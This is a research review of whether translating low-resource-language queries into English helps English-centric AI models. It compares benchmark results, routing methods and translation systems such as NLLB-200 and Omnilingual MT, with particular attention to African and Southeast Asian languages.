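# Translation layers in front of English-centric AI models: can they serve speakers of low-resource languages?

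## The argument for a translation layer

A translation layer is software that lets people use a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in a language the model handles badly. It translates the user's question into English, passes the English to the model, and translates the answer back. These models learn to write and answer questions from very large collections of text, much of it English, and most of them work best in English. Some researchers see the layer as a quick and fairly cheap way to bring the models to people whose languages the AI industry has neglected. Others doubt that it can serve those people well.

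### Languages, models and translators

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech, few trained researchers, or little computing power available for building language technology. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource. In *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo contrasts Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but is well documented. Researchers also apply the label broadly. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025) reviewed 54 studies and found that Bengali and Hindi appeared most often, and that researchers disagreed about whether Turkish was low-resource.

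An English-centric model learned mostly from English text and is strongest in English. Koyejo explains that models do worse the further a task is from their training data, and there is little training data in most languages. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages in languages other than English, holds more than 4 billion documents. About 605 million are in Russian and 332 million in French, while all the African languages together make up less than half a percent.

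English-centric models still learn a good deal of other languages from their training data, so a user can skip the translator and ask a question in Hausa or Zulu. Researchers call this direct inference, and it is the baseline a translation layer has to beat.

Machine translation programs learn mainly from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Some only translate, such as Google Translate and Meta's open model NLLB. General-purpose language models can also translate on request. A translation layer can use either kind.

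### How large the gap is

Three kinds of score are common in this field. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which a model picks the right option. chrF measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a machine translation matches a human reference translation in short sequences of characters. In human error scoring, readers who know both languages mark the mistakes in a translation, usually giving serious ones more weight, and the marks add up to a score. chrF is easy to compute but rather crude, since a good translation in different words scores badly. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) therefore replaces it with SSA-COMET, an automatic score that agrees better with human judgement for African languages.

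The most useful recent figures come from AfroBench-Lite. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) made it as a cheaper version of *AfroBench*, their set of tests covering 64 African languages. It has seven tasks in English and 14 African languages: Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Hausa, Amharic, Xhosa, Shona, Zulu, Igbo, Yoruba, Sesotho, Lingala, Oromo, Luganda and Wolof. Azime and colleagues compare models on it in their October 2026 report. The table shows two of those models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3, a smaller model that anyone can download. The African figures are averages over the 14 languages.

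| Task | What the model must do | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African | Gemma 3, English | Gemma 3, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Match a request such as "freeze account" to one of 40 types | 87.8 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 55.2 |
| Topic | Name the subject of a text | 89.7 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Inference | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 88.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 51.2 |
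| Reading | Answer a multiple-choice question about a passage | 73.9 | 64.8 | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| Knowledge | Answer four-option exam questions in five subjects | 71.4 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | Solve grade-school problems | 82.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 47.5 |
| Translation | Translate from English or French | 73.1 | 47.3 | 68.9 | 33.1 |
| Average | | 81.0 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 52.6 |

GPT-4.1 loses only 3 to 5 points on sorting requests and naming topics, where recognising a few words is probably most of what it needs to do. It loses 21 points on inference and more than 22 on mathematics. I think the mathematics result is the most informative, because a school problem is the same problem in Zulu as in English.

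Gemma 3 loses 40 points on the same problems when the language changes. Its arithmetic ability is the same in both versions, so the lost points must come from the language.

The averages mix six accuracy scores with a chrF-type translation score, which measures something different. Without the translation row, GPT-4.1 averages 82.3 in English and 70.3 in the African languages. The English translation score presumably comes from French, since the task can't be English to English. GPT-4.1's English reading score also looks wrong. It is 20 points below Gemma 3's, and a fault in the prompting or scoring seems likelier than a real difference that large, so GPT-4.1's 9-point reading gap deserves little weight. Meta's LLaMa 4 shows the same problem more clearly, scoring 11.2 on the English exam questions, where blind guessing would earn about 25.

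Six of the seven tasks also require only a label, a letter or a number as the answer. Translation is the only one in which the model has to write in the African language, and GPT-4.1 has its largest gap there, nearly 26 points. Similarly, when Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in many African languages, it often refused or replied in English for Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara, among others.

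Scores vary widely across the 14 languages in the average. On topic classification, Google's Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, and worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. Most African languages have no score. The continent has more than 2,000, and only 57 appear in FLORES-200, the set of translated sentences used in much of this testing.

Both models in the table date from 2025, and the gap has since narrowed for the best models. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 10 to 14 points lower in African languages than in English on tests of inference and exam knowledge. The November 2026 figures in Anthropic's *Multilingual support* show a much smaller gap. They give each model's score on Global-MMLU, an exam-style test in 42 languages, as a percentage of its own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% in Yoruba and 99.2% in Swahili,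 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% and 94.0%. By the same measure, GPT-4.1 scored about 84% on the AfroBench-Lite exam questions, though that is a different test averaged over more languages. Yoruba and Swahili are also among the 15 African languages that Azime and colleagues rate as best prepared for AI. Anthropic publishes no figure for Wolof or Fon.

### The chain, step by step

Suppose a farmer in Uganda asks in Luganda why her cassava leaves have yellow patches. With a translation layer, her question passes through five stages.

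1. She types the question or speaks it. If she speaks, a speech recognition program turns the sound into written Luganda.
2. A translator turns the Luganda into English. This is inbound translation.
3. The English-centric model reads the English question and writes an English answer.
4. A translator turns that answer into Luganda. This is outbound translation, and the program need not be the one that handled the inbound step.
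5. The farmer reads the answer on a screen, or a speech synthesis program reads it aloud.

Each program works only from what the previous one produced. The model never receives the Luganda, and the farmer normally never sees the English.

### McGiff and Nikolov's proposal

McGiff and Nikolov make the case for a translation layer in their review of research on building text-generating models where data is scarce. Half of the 54 papers they selected from 642 dealt with translation. They suggest this is likely because communities need translation early on, as a step towards other language tools, and because the materials for building a translator are easier to get than those for a model that can hold a conversation.

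They then suggest that a strong translation model could, "in theory", give speakers of low-resource languages access to generative AI by translating the input and output of a better-resourced model that works in English or another majority language. They think this could be a sustainable way to reduce language inequality in the digital world, since such translators could be wrapped around future leading models "with relative ease".

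McGiff and Nikolov present the translation layer as a proposal. They give it one paragraph of their discussion, with no experiment to support it, and end by asking for research into whether it is feasible and how good the output would be. Elsewhere in the review, they also call for openly released models that have learned the low-resource languages themselves, which would need no translator.

### What the argument assumes

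The proposal rests on four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The argument depends on a translator needing less data and money than a full model. McGiff and Nikolov support this by noting that a conversational model requires large collections of labelled examples for each task and, usually, an existing model to start from. But a translator can need less than a full model even when a language has too little data or money for either. A translation layer must also work in both directions and, for users who do not read, include speech tools.

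A translation layer helps only if translation errors lower the model's score by less than the gap between its English score and its score when working directly in the African languages. Suppose inbound translation garbles one question in ten and the model gets every garbled question wrong. GPT-4.1's English mathematics score would fall from 82.4 to about 74, still well above the 59.9 it earns working directly in the African languages. On intent classification, its score would fall from 87.8 to 79, below the 84.4 it earns directly. This estimate leaves out errors in translating the answer back, which matter when the answer is a paragraph rather than a letter. In their review's discussion of machine-translated training data, McGiff and Nikolov warn that lost meaning could corrupt factual answers.

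The argument also requires that an operator can swap in a better English model without rebuilding the layer. This is possible because the translator and the model exchange ordinary English text. McGiff and Nikolov's use of the word "sustainable" depends on this being possible. A swap may not increase the layer's advantage over direct inference, however, because the new model may also be better at the user's own language, as the Yoruba figures for Claude Fable 5.2 suggest.

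Finally, the argument requires that this kind of access reduce language inequality. A good translation score cannot establish that, because it is a claim about people and institutions. Koyejo says speakers without usable AI stand to lose several things, including help with medical questions and a fair chance at jobs that now involve these tools. A working layer could supply some of that. But *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) attributes the gap to unequal resources, scarce data and wider global inequities, and putting a translator in front of someone else's model may leave all of those unchanged. Koyejo thinks translation can be "a good bootstrap" but is unlikely to solve the problem. He cites work on Vietnamese in which automatic translations made sense word by word but were highly unnatural.

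## Deciding whether to translate the question at all

Developers of a translation layer must first decide whether the model should read the question in English or in the user's language. Pre-translation gives the model an English version, produced either by a separate translator or by the answering model itself, which researchers call self-translation. Direct inference leaves the question in the original language. Some systems combine the two, translating only part of a prompt or only the questions the model is likely to misread. The best option depends mostly on how well the model already reads the language.

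### The first comparisons

Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) tested self-translation in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* They showed a model a few sample translations, had it translate each test question into English, and then asked it the English version. Across five tasks, the models did better this way than when they answered the original question. The models had no outside translator, so they evidently understood the questions well enough to translate them but couldn't make full use of that understanding when they worked in the original language.

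Intrator, Halfon and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Language Barrier*, got the opposite result with PaLM2, a pair of models that Google had trained on large multilingual datasets. They tested 108 languages on six benchmarks, using Google Translate for the translations. The broadest benchmark was Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, which they ran in 104 languages. The larger PaLM2 scored 88.4% with direct inference and 84.3% with pre-translation, and direct inference did better in 95% of the languages. The smaller PaLM2 scored 77.8% and 76.7%, respectively.

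They argue that averages mislead because a few languages can dominate them, so they prefer to count the languages in which each method wins. When they recounted an earlier study of GPT-4 this way, direct inference won in most languages even though pre-translation had the better average. But this count gives a language that loses half a point the same weight as one that loses thirty, and a translation layer is meant to fix the large losses.

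Across all six benchmarks, the larger PaLM2 consistently did better with direct inference in 94 of the 108 languages. Pre-translation was consistently better in seven: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. All seven are low-resource and five are African. Bambara, Oromo and Tigrinya are also among the languages in which Azime and colleagues found GPT-4o refusing or replying in English. But direct inference did better in more than 85% of the 60 low-resource languages in the study.

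Intrator and colleagues also tested outbound translation, which most of this research skips. On three benchmarks that require a written answer, they translated the model's English answer back into the user's language before scoring it. On XQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, the larger PaLM2 scored 85.9 without translation and 78.7 with it. When they scored everything in English instead, the gap fell from 7.2 points to 3.6, so translating the answers back probably caused part of the loss.

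### Translating part of a prompt

The parts of a prompt can be in different languages. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) tried the instruction, the text to work on, the worked examples and the output each in English and in the original language. They tested up to 24 set-ups per task on four tasks in 35 languages, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and with Google Translate as the translator.

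In every reported language, at least one mixture matched or beat both direct inference and full pre-translation. In Swahili, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best mixture scored 0.73, while the reported percentages imply about 0.57 for full translation and 0.46 for direct inference. Such comparisons favor the mixtures, because the best of 24 set-ups will beat a single baseline partly by luck. With 250 examples per language, each score has a random error of about three points. Luck can't explain the 16-point lead in Swahili, but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

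Whether translation helps seems to depend on the task, which is more useful to know than the size of the gains. When the model had to copy its answer out of a passage, leaving the passage in the original language raised the score in every language tested. In Russian, full translation cut the question-answering score to roughly 0.17, though GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.77 on the English version of the task. The Russian passages were themselves translated from English, so the model is very unlikely to have misunderstood them when they were translated back. The loss almost certainly came from translating the answer back into Russian, where it had to match the passage word for word. For summaries in Uzbek, Persian, Nepali and Azerbaijani, however, English instructions were associated with clearly higher scores.

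### Larger gains in the weakest languages

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared direct inference with translation in ten languages on Global-MMLU, the exam-style test that Anthropic also uses. The study used two open models, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in seven of the languages.

| Language | DeepSeek, direct | DeepSeek, translated | Llama, direct | Llama, translated |
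|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 43.0 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | 54.4 | 67.0 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 | 60.5 | 76.5 |
| German | 84.6 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 76.9 |
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | 79.5 | 78.5 |

Translation raises scores by about 20 points in Yoruba with either model, but does not raise them in Chinese. On MMLU-ProX, a harder exam with more answer options, translation lowered Llama's scores by 6.7 points in German and even by 1.7 in Swahili, but still raised them by 17 in Yoruba.

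DeepSeek's score of 36.7% in Korean can't be an accurate measure of how well it reads the language. Wu and colleagues suggest that Korean is severely underrepresented in the training data, but the model would then read Korean worse than Yoruba. In a separate run, they left the question in Korean and wrote only the instructions in English, and the score rose to 86.6%, which a model that can't read Korean would not reach. The problem is more likely in the Korean instructions, which they made with Google Translate and which told the model to end its reply in an exact format. Without Korean, DeepSeek's average gain from translation falls from 9.3 points to 4.9.

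The Yoruba comparison in the same run changed two things at once. The direct condition gave both the question and the instructions in Yoruba, while the translated condition gave the instructions in English and told the model to translate the question before solving it. The model scored 45.2% with everything in Yoruba, 64.0% with translation, and 64.4% with English instructions and the question still in Yoruba. English instructions alone therefore produced the whole gain in Yoruba, and about three quarters of the gain in Swahili and Sinhala. (The caption credits these figures to Llama, but they are much closer to the DeepSeek results.) An operator could get most of this benefit without a translator by writing the instructions in English and leaving the user's question in its original language.

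The appendix also shows that the answering model did the translating itself, within the same reply. These results therefore apply to self-translation and don't show how a separate translator would have done. A better translator might have raised the Yoruba result well above 61.6%.

### Why English can help a model that knows the language

A technique called the logit lens takes a language model's internal state at an intermediate layer and finds the word it lies closest to. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used it in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* and found that models make key decisions in representations close to English, whatever the languages of the question and answer. For words that carry much of the meaning, an English-like representation came first and the word in the output language later. They studied French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, which are all well-resourced, so applying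 the finding to Yoruba is an extrapolation. If the finding holds for Yoruba, a model that reads Yoruba directly is already translating internally, and a translation layer in front of the model replaces that step with one that may be better.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, measured how much that step matters. They studied reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, usually in English even when the question is in another language. They divided the process into understanding the question, reasoning, and writing the reply, then corrected one stage at a time.

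Their Swahili result on easy mathematics problems shows how the method works. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. Starting the model's working with the correct English version of the question raised the Swahili score to 88.0%. Taking the answer from the working instead of the final reply, which removes errors in writing the reply, raised it only to 31.7%. Both changes together gave 90.1%. They calculate each correction's share of the gap by averaging what it adds alone and what it adds on top of the other. Failure to understand the question accounts for ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)], or about 58.6 points, nearly nine tenths of the gap. Errors in writing the reply account for ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)], a little over 2 points. They assign the remaining 6.4 points to reasoning.

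The small share for writing means little, because the answer to these problems is a number. A test with a real translator supports the large share for understanding. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate the same kind of problems for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 8.0% to 88.5% in Zulu, from 8.5% to 78.4% in Yoruba and from 32.5% to 84.8% in Swahili. In Arabic, which it already read well, the score rose only from 89.3% to 91.2%.

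Across ten languages and five models, Kang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between how well a model translates a language into English and how close its mathematics score in that language is to its best score. This limits self-translation, because a small model that can't understand a Yoruba problem can't translate it either. It needs a translator that is better at Yoruba.

In *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced some of the models' wrong answers in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, to the word "lawas". It means "week" in their Ilocano problems but "body" in Cebuano, a related and more widely spoken language, and models given an Ilocano arithmetic problem started reasoning about health. A model that made this mistake would probably also write "body" if it translated the problem into English itself.

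*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but that translating the question into English sometimes produced mistakes that direct reasoning would likely have avoided. This fits the German and Chinese results. When a model already reads a language well, translation can improve little and can still introduce errors.

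### Choosing question by question

If translation helps some questions and hurts others, a system could in principle pick the better method for each question, which researchers call routing. Wu and colleagues built a router that has the model answer every question with and without translation, and a small classifier picks between the two replies. The classifier's most informative inputs were measures of how many words the question, the answer and the reply share. They trained it on a tenth of the questions, using only those that exactly one method had answered correctly.

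The router scored 82.3% with DeepSeek on Global-MMLU, compared with 81.7% for always translating and 72.5% for never translating. An oracle that always picked the right reply when either method produced one would have scored 88.3%, so the router gained 0.6 of the 6.6 points available above always translating. The oracle's score somewhat overstates what a router could achieve because it includes lucky guesses. Two independent blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 25% for a single guess.

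Picking the better method once for each language is much simpler than using the router and does nearly as well. On the harder MMLU-ProX exam, Llama averaged 53.9% with translation everywhere and 58.5% with the router. Picking by language from the published scores would have given 57.3%, with no classifier and only one answer per question.

Wu and colleagues also report that translation helped most where it was worst. They scored each of the model's translations by chrF against the original English question. Translation raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 14 points on the worst-translated tenth, from 53.2% to 67.3%, and by 9 points over all questions, from 72.5% to 81.7%. They conclude that whether translation helps depends more on a language's resources than on translation quality. The worst translations come mostly from Yoruba and the other low-resource languages, where the model also does worst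 on the untranslated questions, so even a poor translation improved its accuracy. Quality still mattered, since accuracy with translation was 14 points lower on the worst tenth than overall.

Other routers try to avoid answering twice. Kang and colleagues trained a detector to flag the questions that Qwen3-4B had misread, and translated only those. Translating about 20% of the questions raised the average on easy mathematics from 81.1% to 88.0%, compared with 89.4% when all were translated.

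Kang and Kim trained the model itself to request a translation. For each training question, they collected four answers from the original and four with a correct English version, and marked translation as useful if it raised the share of right answers by at least half. In training, a right answer earned 1 point, or 1.1 if the model had requested a useful translation and 0.9 if it had requested an unneeded one. A wrong answer earned nothing. Over four test sets, the trained model averaged 54.4% accuracy while translating a fifth of the questions, compared with 44.9% with no translation and 55.4% with every question translated.

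Despite that average, the trained model did badly in Yoruba. It scored 56.3% on the easy mathematics problems, while translating every question gave 78.4%. It requested translation too rarely in a language it could hardly read. Translating everything in Swahili, Telugu, Yoruba and Zulu, and nothing in the other six languages, would have averaged 86.2% on this test, compared with the trained model's 82.9%.

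Asking a model whether it needs help works badly when it hasn't been trained to judge this. When Wu and colleagues asked the model to choose a method, it scored 82.8%, below the 84.0% it got by always translating. Kang and Kim had Qwen3-4B report whether it had understood each problem, then reran the ones it reported not understanding. It scored 63.5%, slightly worse than direct inference.

### Confidence as well as accuracy

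A wrong answer does more harm when the model is sure of it, so users need good calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of right answers. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) tested the calibration of Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in nine languages, asking each question in the original language, in English, or in both.

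For Urdu and Yoruba, the lowest-resource group tested, giving Qwen the question in English raised its score on Belebele from 46.0% to 85.4% and reduced its calibration error. On the exam questions of MMLU-ProX, giving it both languages worked best, with a score of 44.6% against 28.6% for the original language alone, but its calibration error rose from about 13 points to 18, making its confidence less reliable. In some cases, a model answered correctly from one language but wrongly when given both.

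Their Llama results on Belebele are weak evidence that translation fails to help Llama, because something probably went wrong in the fully English condition. Belebele has the same questions in every language, so a model's score on fully English prompts should be about the same whichever language the English replaces. Qwen's scores are, staying between 85% and 88%. Llama's fall from 81.8% for the high-resource group to 44.3% for the low-resource group, and nearly match its scores on prompts without any English.

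Mitra and Agrawal use these findings to build two routers. The one with the larger accuracy gains picks out groups of questions with a high measured risk of error. For those questions only, it has the model reason in the original language, then in English, and then reconcile the two. This router raised Qwen's low-resource score on Belebele by 37.7 points over direct inference, to 83.6%, but using English alone had already reached 85.4%.

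### What translated benchmarks can show

Most of these experiments share a design that favours translation. The questions in Global-MMLU, MMLU-ProX, Belebele and XQuAD were written in English and then translated into the other languages. A system that puts the Yoruba version of such a question into English is therefore translating it back into its original language. The Yoruba follows the English closely and contains nothing that English lacks a word for. The model may even have seen the original question in its training data. Kang and colleagues, in the Swahili experiment, and Mitra and Agrawal go further and give the model the benchmark's own English text, so they measure what a perfect translator would achieve.

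Translation would probably help Yoruba and Swahili less on questions that people wrote in those languages, such as a farmer's question about her cassava, because these have no English original. These experiments can't show how much less. The bias should have favoured translation, so Intrator and colleagues' result for PaLM2 is stronger because direct inference still did better.

One recent experiment avoids this problem because its claims differ from language to language and are not translations of one English set. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave small models fact-checking articles and asked for verdicts on 190 claims in each of several European languages. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 17.9% on the Romanian claims, 50.5% after GPT-4o-mini had translated them into English, and 80.0% on the English claims. Translation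 raised its Greek score from 24.7% to 64.2%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gained much less in Romanian, rising from 34.2% to 42.6%.

These scores mostly measure how often a model rejects false claims. Nearly all the claims were false and none was labelled true, so a model could score about 90% in Romanian by answering "refuted" every time. Llama gave that answer more often after translation, but the data can't show whether it would also have started rejecting true claims. The comparison with English is also loose, because the English claims were different.

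Multiple-choice benchmarks also don't test outbound translation, since the model returns only a letter. A layer that scores well on Global-MMLU may still produce poor Yoruba. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) suggests this is a real risk. It tested models by translating text into other languages and back, and scored the errors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on high-resource languages and 75.4 on a group of African and South American ones. The next-best model scored only 43.7 on that group.

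Few experiments compare writing an answer directly with composing it in English first. The PaLM2 results favoured writing directly. Han and colleagues asked models to summarise English articles in Southeast Asian languages, either directly or by writing an English summary and then translating it. The two-step method worked better for some newer models, and it helped most in low-resource languages. SEA-LION, an open model adapted for the region, gained 4.4 chrF points in those languages and 1.0 in better-resourced ones. Because the articles were already in English, the experiment tests only translation out of English, not into it.

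### The newest models

The strongest answering models in the comparisons above, PaLM2 and DeepSeek-v3.1, are well behind the models of late 2026. For the newer models, the best guide is the gap between their scores in English and in low-resource languages, which translation would have to close. Han and colleagues measured this gap in October 2026 on professionally translated tests in 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table gives scores in English and the average over eight languages they class as low-resource, including Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Ilocano. Reading scores measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct phrase.

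| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Science, English | Science, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 96.0 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
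| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 87.6 | 38.8 | 52.0 | 24.5 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Flawless translation into English could raise Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores by about 3 points in mathematics and less than half a point in science. A real translator makes mistakes, which could easily lower the scores by more than that. The gap in reading is larger, at 6 points, but the answer must be an exact phrase from the passage, and translating the passage hurt performance in that kind of task. Llama 3.1 could still gain close to 50 points in mathematics.

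The language a model reasons in also seems to matter less for stronger models. Han and colleagues found that models did as well or better throughout when they reasoned in English rather than in the language of the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed nearly the same either way in mathematics, while smaller open models gained more from English, especially in science.

Neither this table nor Anthropic's figures for Yoruba and Swahili cover the languages with the least data. Khmer is an official language with a large written record compared with Fon or Wolof. The seven languages in which pre-translation helped PaLM2 were mostly like Fon and Wolof. The case for translating a question before giving it to a frontier model now rests mainly on such languages, and none of these comparisons tested them.

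### A rule for choosing

An operator can start by giving the model the same test questions in English and in the user's language, with the instructions in English both times. If the two scores are within about five points, the question should go to the model untranslated. Self-translation lowered Llama 3.3's MMLU-ProX scores by about six points in Chinese, Spanish and German, which all translate well, so there is little to gain from translating when the gap is only five points. On exam-style questions, the strongest current models are already within that range in Swahili, Khmer and probably Yoruba.

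If the gap is wider, translating every question in that language is safer. Routing question by question is worthwhile mainly in languages the model reads fairly well, where translation helps about as often as it hurts. A small model needs a separate translator because it will misread a question when translating it, just as it does when answering it directly.

Many languages have no benchmark. Because translation and mathematics scores are closely linked, a small translation test can serve as a rough substitute. The operator can ask the model to translate a few dozen everyday sentences into English and have a bilingual reader check them. If the model garbles them, it will probably garble users' questions too.

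The task can override all of this. If the answer must quote the user's own document, the document should stay in its original language, whatever language the instructions are in. Questions about local custom are another exception, since Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Translation All You Need?* that prompts in the user's language tended to do better on them. When the answer is a paragraph of advice, scores on tests with multiple-choice or numeric answers can't settle which method to use, so readers of the language have to compare what the model writes directly in it with a translation from English. All these measurements should be repeated for each new model.

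## Choosing a translator for each direction

A translation layer translates the user's message into English (inbound) and the model's reply into the user's language (outbound). A program that is good at one direction may be bad at the other, and nearly all are worse at outbound. An operator can use a different program for each direction, choosing among commercial translation services, general chatbots and specialised open models.

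### What each choice offers

Google Translate, the best-known commercial service, has covered more than 240 languages since an expansion in 2024. Its phone app can store some of them for use offline, but software that calls the service needs an internet connection. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) compares it with 14 other systems on 22 language pairs, using COMET, a program that predicts how a human would rate a translation. Google Translate and Tower-Plus-72B, an open model built for translation, scored highest on most pairs.

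Most systems did much worse on Arabic to Hebrew, English to Tamil and Khmer to English. Qian and Scherrer link this to how much of a model's fixed list of tokens each language uses. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, in which a model reads and writes. In nearly all the models, 3,000 sentences in Khmer, Tamil or Hebrew used a notably small share of the list. For most models, this share had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.7 with the COMET scores. Khmer and Tamil still have far more written text than Fon or Luganda, so the comparison doesn't show how well Google Translate handles the languages that most need a translation layer.

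A general chatbot has no fixed list of languages and will attempt any language a user names, including ones it can't write. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT run on their makers' servers. Open models such as Google's Gemma 3 can run offline, but the largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which take up about 54 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes each.

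Meta's NLLB-200, a specialised open model from 2022, covers 200 languages, and a widely used version with 3.3 billion parameters can run offline on a good laptop. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) compared it with general models while testing a newer Meta system. The comparison used FLORES+, an extended version of FLORES-200, and scored translations with chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words. In the languages with the least translated text, NLLB-200 scored 49.3 into English and Gemma 3 scored 48.1. Out of English, NLLB-200 scored 32.5 and Gemma 3 scored 26.4. NLLB-200 is therefore worth having mainly for translating out of English, since a much larger chatbot translates the question into English nearly as well.

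### Chatbots on 43 Ghanaian languages

NLLB-200 doesn't cover most African languages, and for many of them an operator may have only a chatbot to try. In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 general models on 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major multilingual translation test. They collected verses in each language and in English from YouVersion, a Bible app, and gave every model the same 200 verses per language with no example translations. They scored the translations with chrF and with BLEU, which counts matching words and short runs of words. The table shows average scores across all 43 languages for seven of the models.

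| Model | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K2 (open) | 16.5 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open) | 13.7 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B (open) | 4.2 | 19.9 |

Even the best scores are low. Ten of the 19 models have chrF scores between 18.9 and 22.4, which is probably close to what unrelated text in the same alphabet would get. Every model small enough to run on an ordinary computer is in that range, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is only seven points above it. Moore and colleagues don't explicitly say whether the models translated into English or out of it, so we can't tell from the scores which direction is weaker.

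Oddly, Siwu averages 25.7 across the models on the mean of BLEU and chrF, although it has few speakers. That puts it ahead of Twi at 21.8 and Ewe at 16.5, with Nkonya last at 11.7. Moore and colleagues think the quality of each Bible translation affects the scores. They also report an accuracy percentage, on which Twi comes first, but they don't explain how they calculated it.

One study of chatbot translation for Ghanaian languages found no model that combined high scores with consistency across languages, and concluded that chatbots aren't yet reliable enough to translate these languages at scale. The low scores support this conclusion better than the consistency measure does. The study defines consistency as the inverse of the spread in a model's scores, so a model that does badly in every language can count as consistent. This is probably why ByteDance's Seed-OSS counts as consistent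 with a BLEU score of 5.

The Bible is available in more Ghanaian languages than any other text source, but its verses are a poor test for a translation layer. They lack modern words such as "password" and "vaccine", and a model that translates scripture well may fail on ordinary conversation. Some models may have seen the same translations in training, which would raise their scores. A model that uses a different dialect or spelling from the published translation scores lower even when its text is correct. Moore and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and they had no speakers rate the output.

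They also left out Google Translate and NLLB-200, so the results can't show whether a chatbot is the better choice for Twi or Ewe. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones differ widely. In the round-trip test described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash did far better than every other model on African and South American languages, so an operator who decides to use a chatbot still has to choose carefully which one.

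### How Meta built Omnilingual MT

Meta published Omnilingual MT in March 2026 to reach the languages that NLLB-200 leaves out. It handles more than 1,600 languages, counting a language written in two scripts as two.

For a large share of these languages, the Bible is the only translated text, and the team used it in about 1,600 languages. They added dictionary entries for about 1,000 languages, web pages and PDF documents in more than 2,000, and smaller collections for groups such as Creole languages. They also commissioned MeDLEy, a set of 605 paragraphs written in five languages and professionally translated into 109 low-resource languages.

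Web text in a low-resource language usually has no translation, so the team made training pairs from it by back-translation. A model translates the text into English, and the system then trains on the pair in the opposite direction. It therefore learns to write the language from genuine text, even if the English is clumsy. In a trial with a three-billion-parameter model, this raised the chrF++ score for translating English into low-resource languages from 17.0 to 20.8.

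They also dealt with the token problem that Qian and Scherrer describe. Llama 3, the Meta model they started from, has a list of 128,000 tokens chosen for a few major languages, so it breaks words in other languages into tiny fragments. They doubled the list using text in about 1,500 languages, which cut the average FLORES+ sentence from 81 tokens to 45. In a trial with a one-billion-parameter model, the chrF++ score for translation out of English rose from 17.8 to 22.5.

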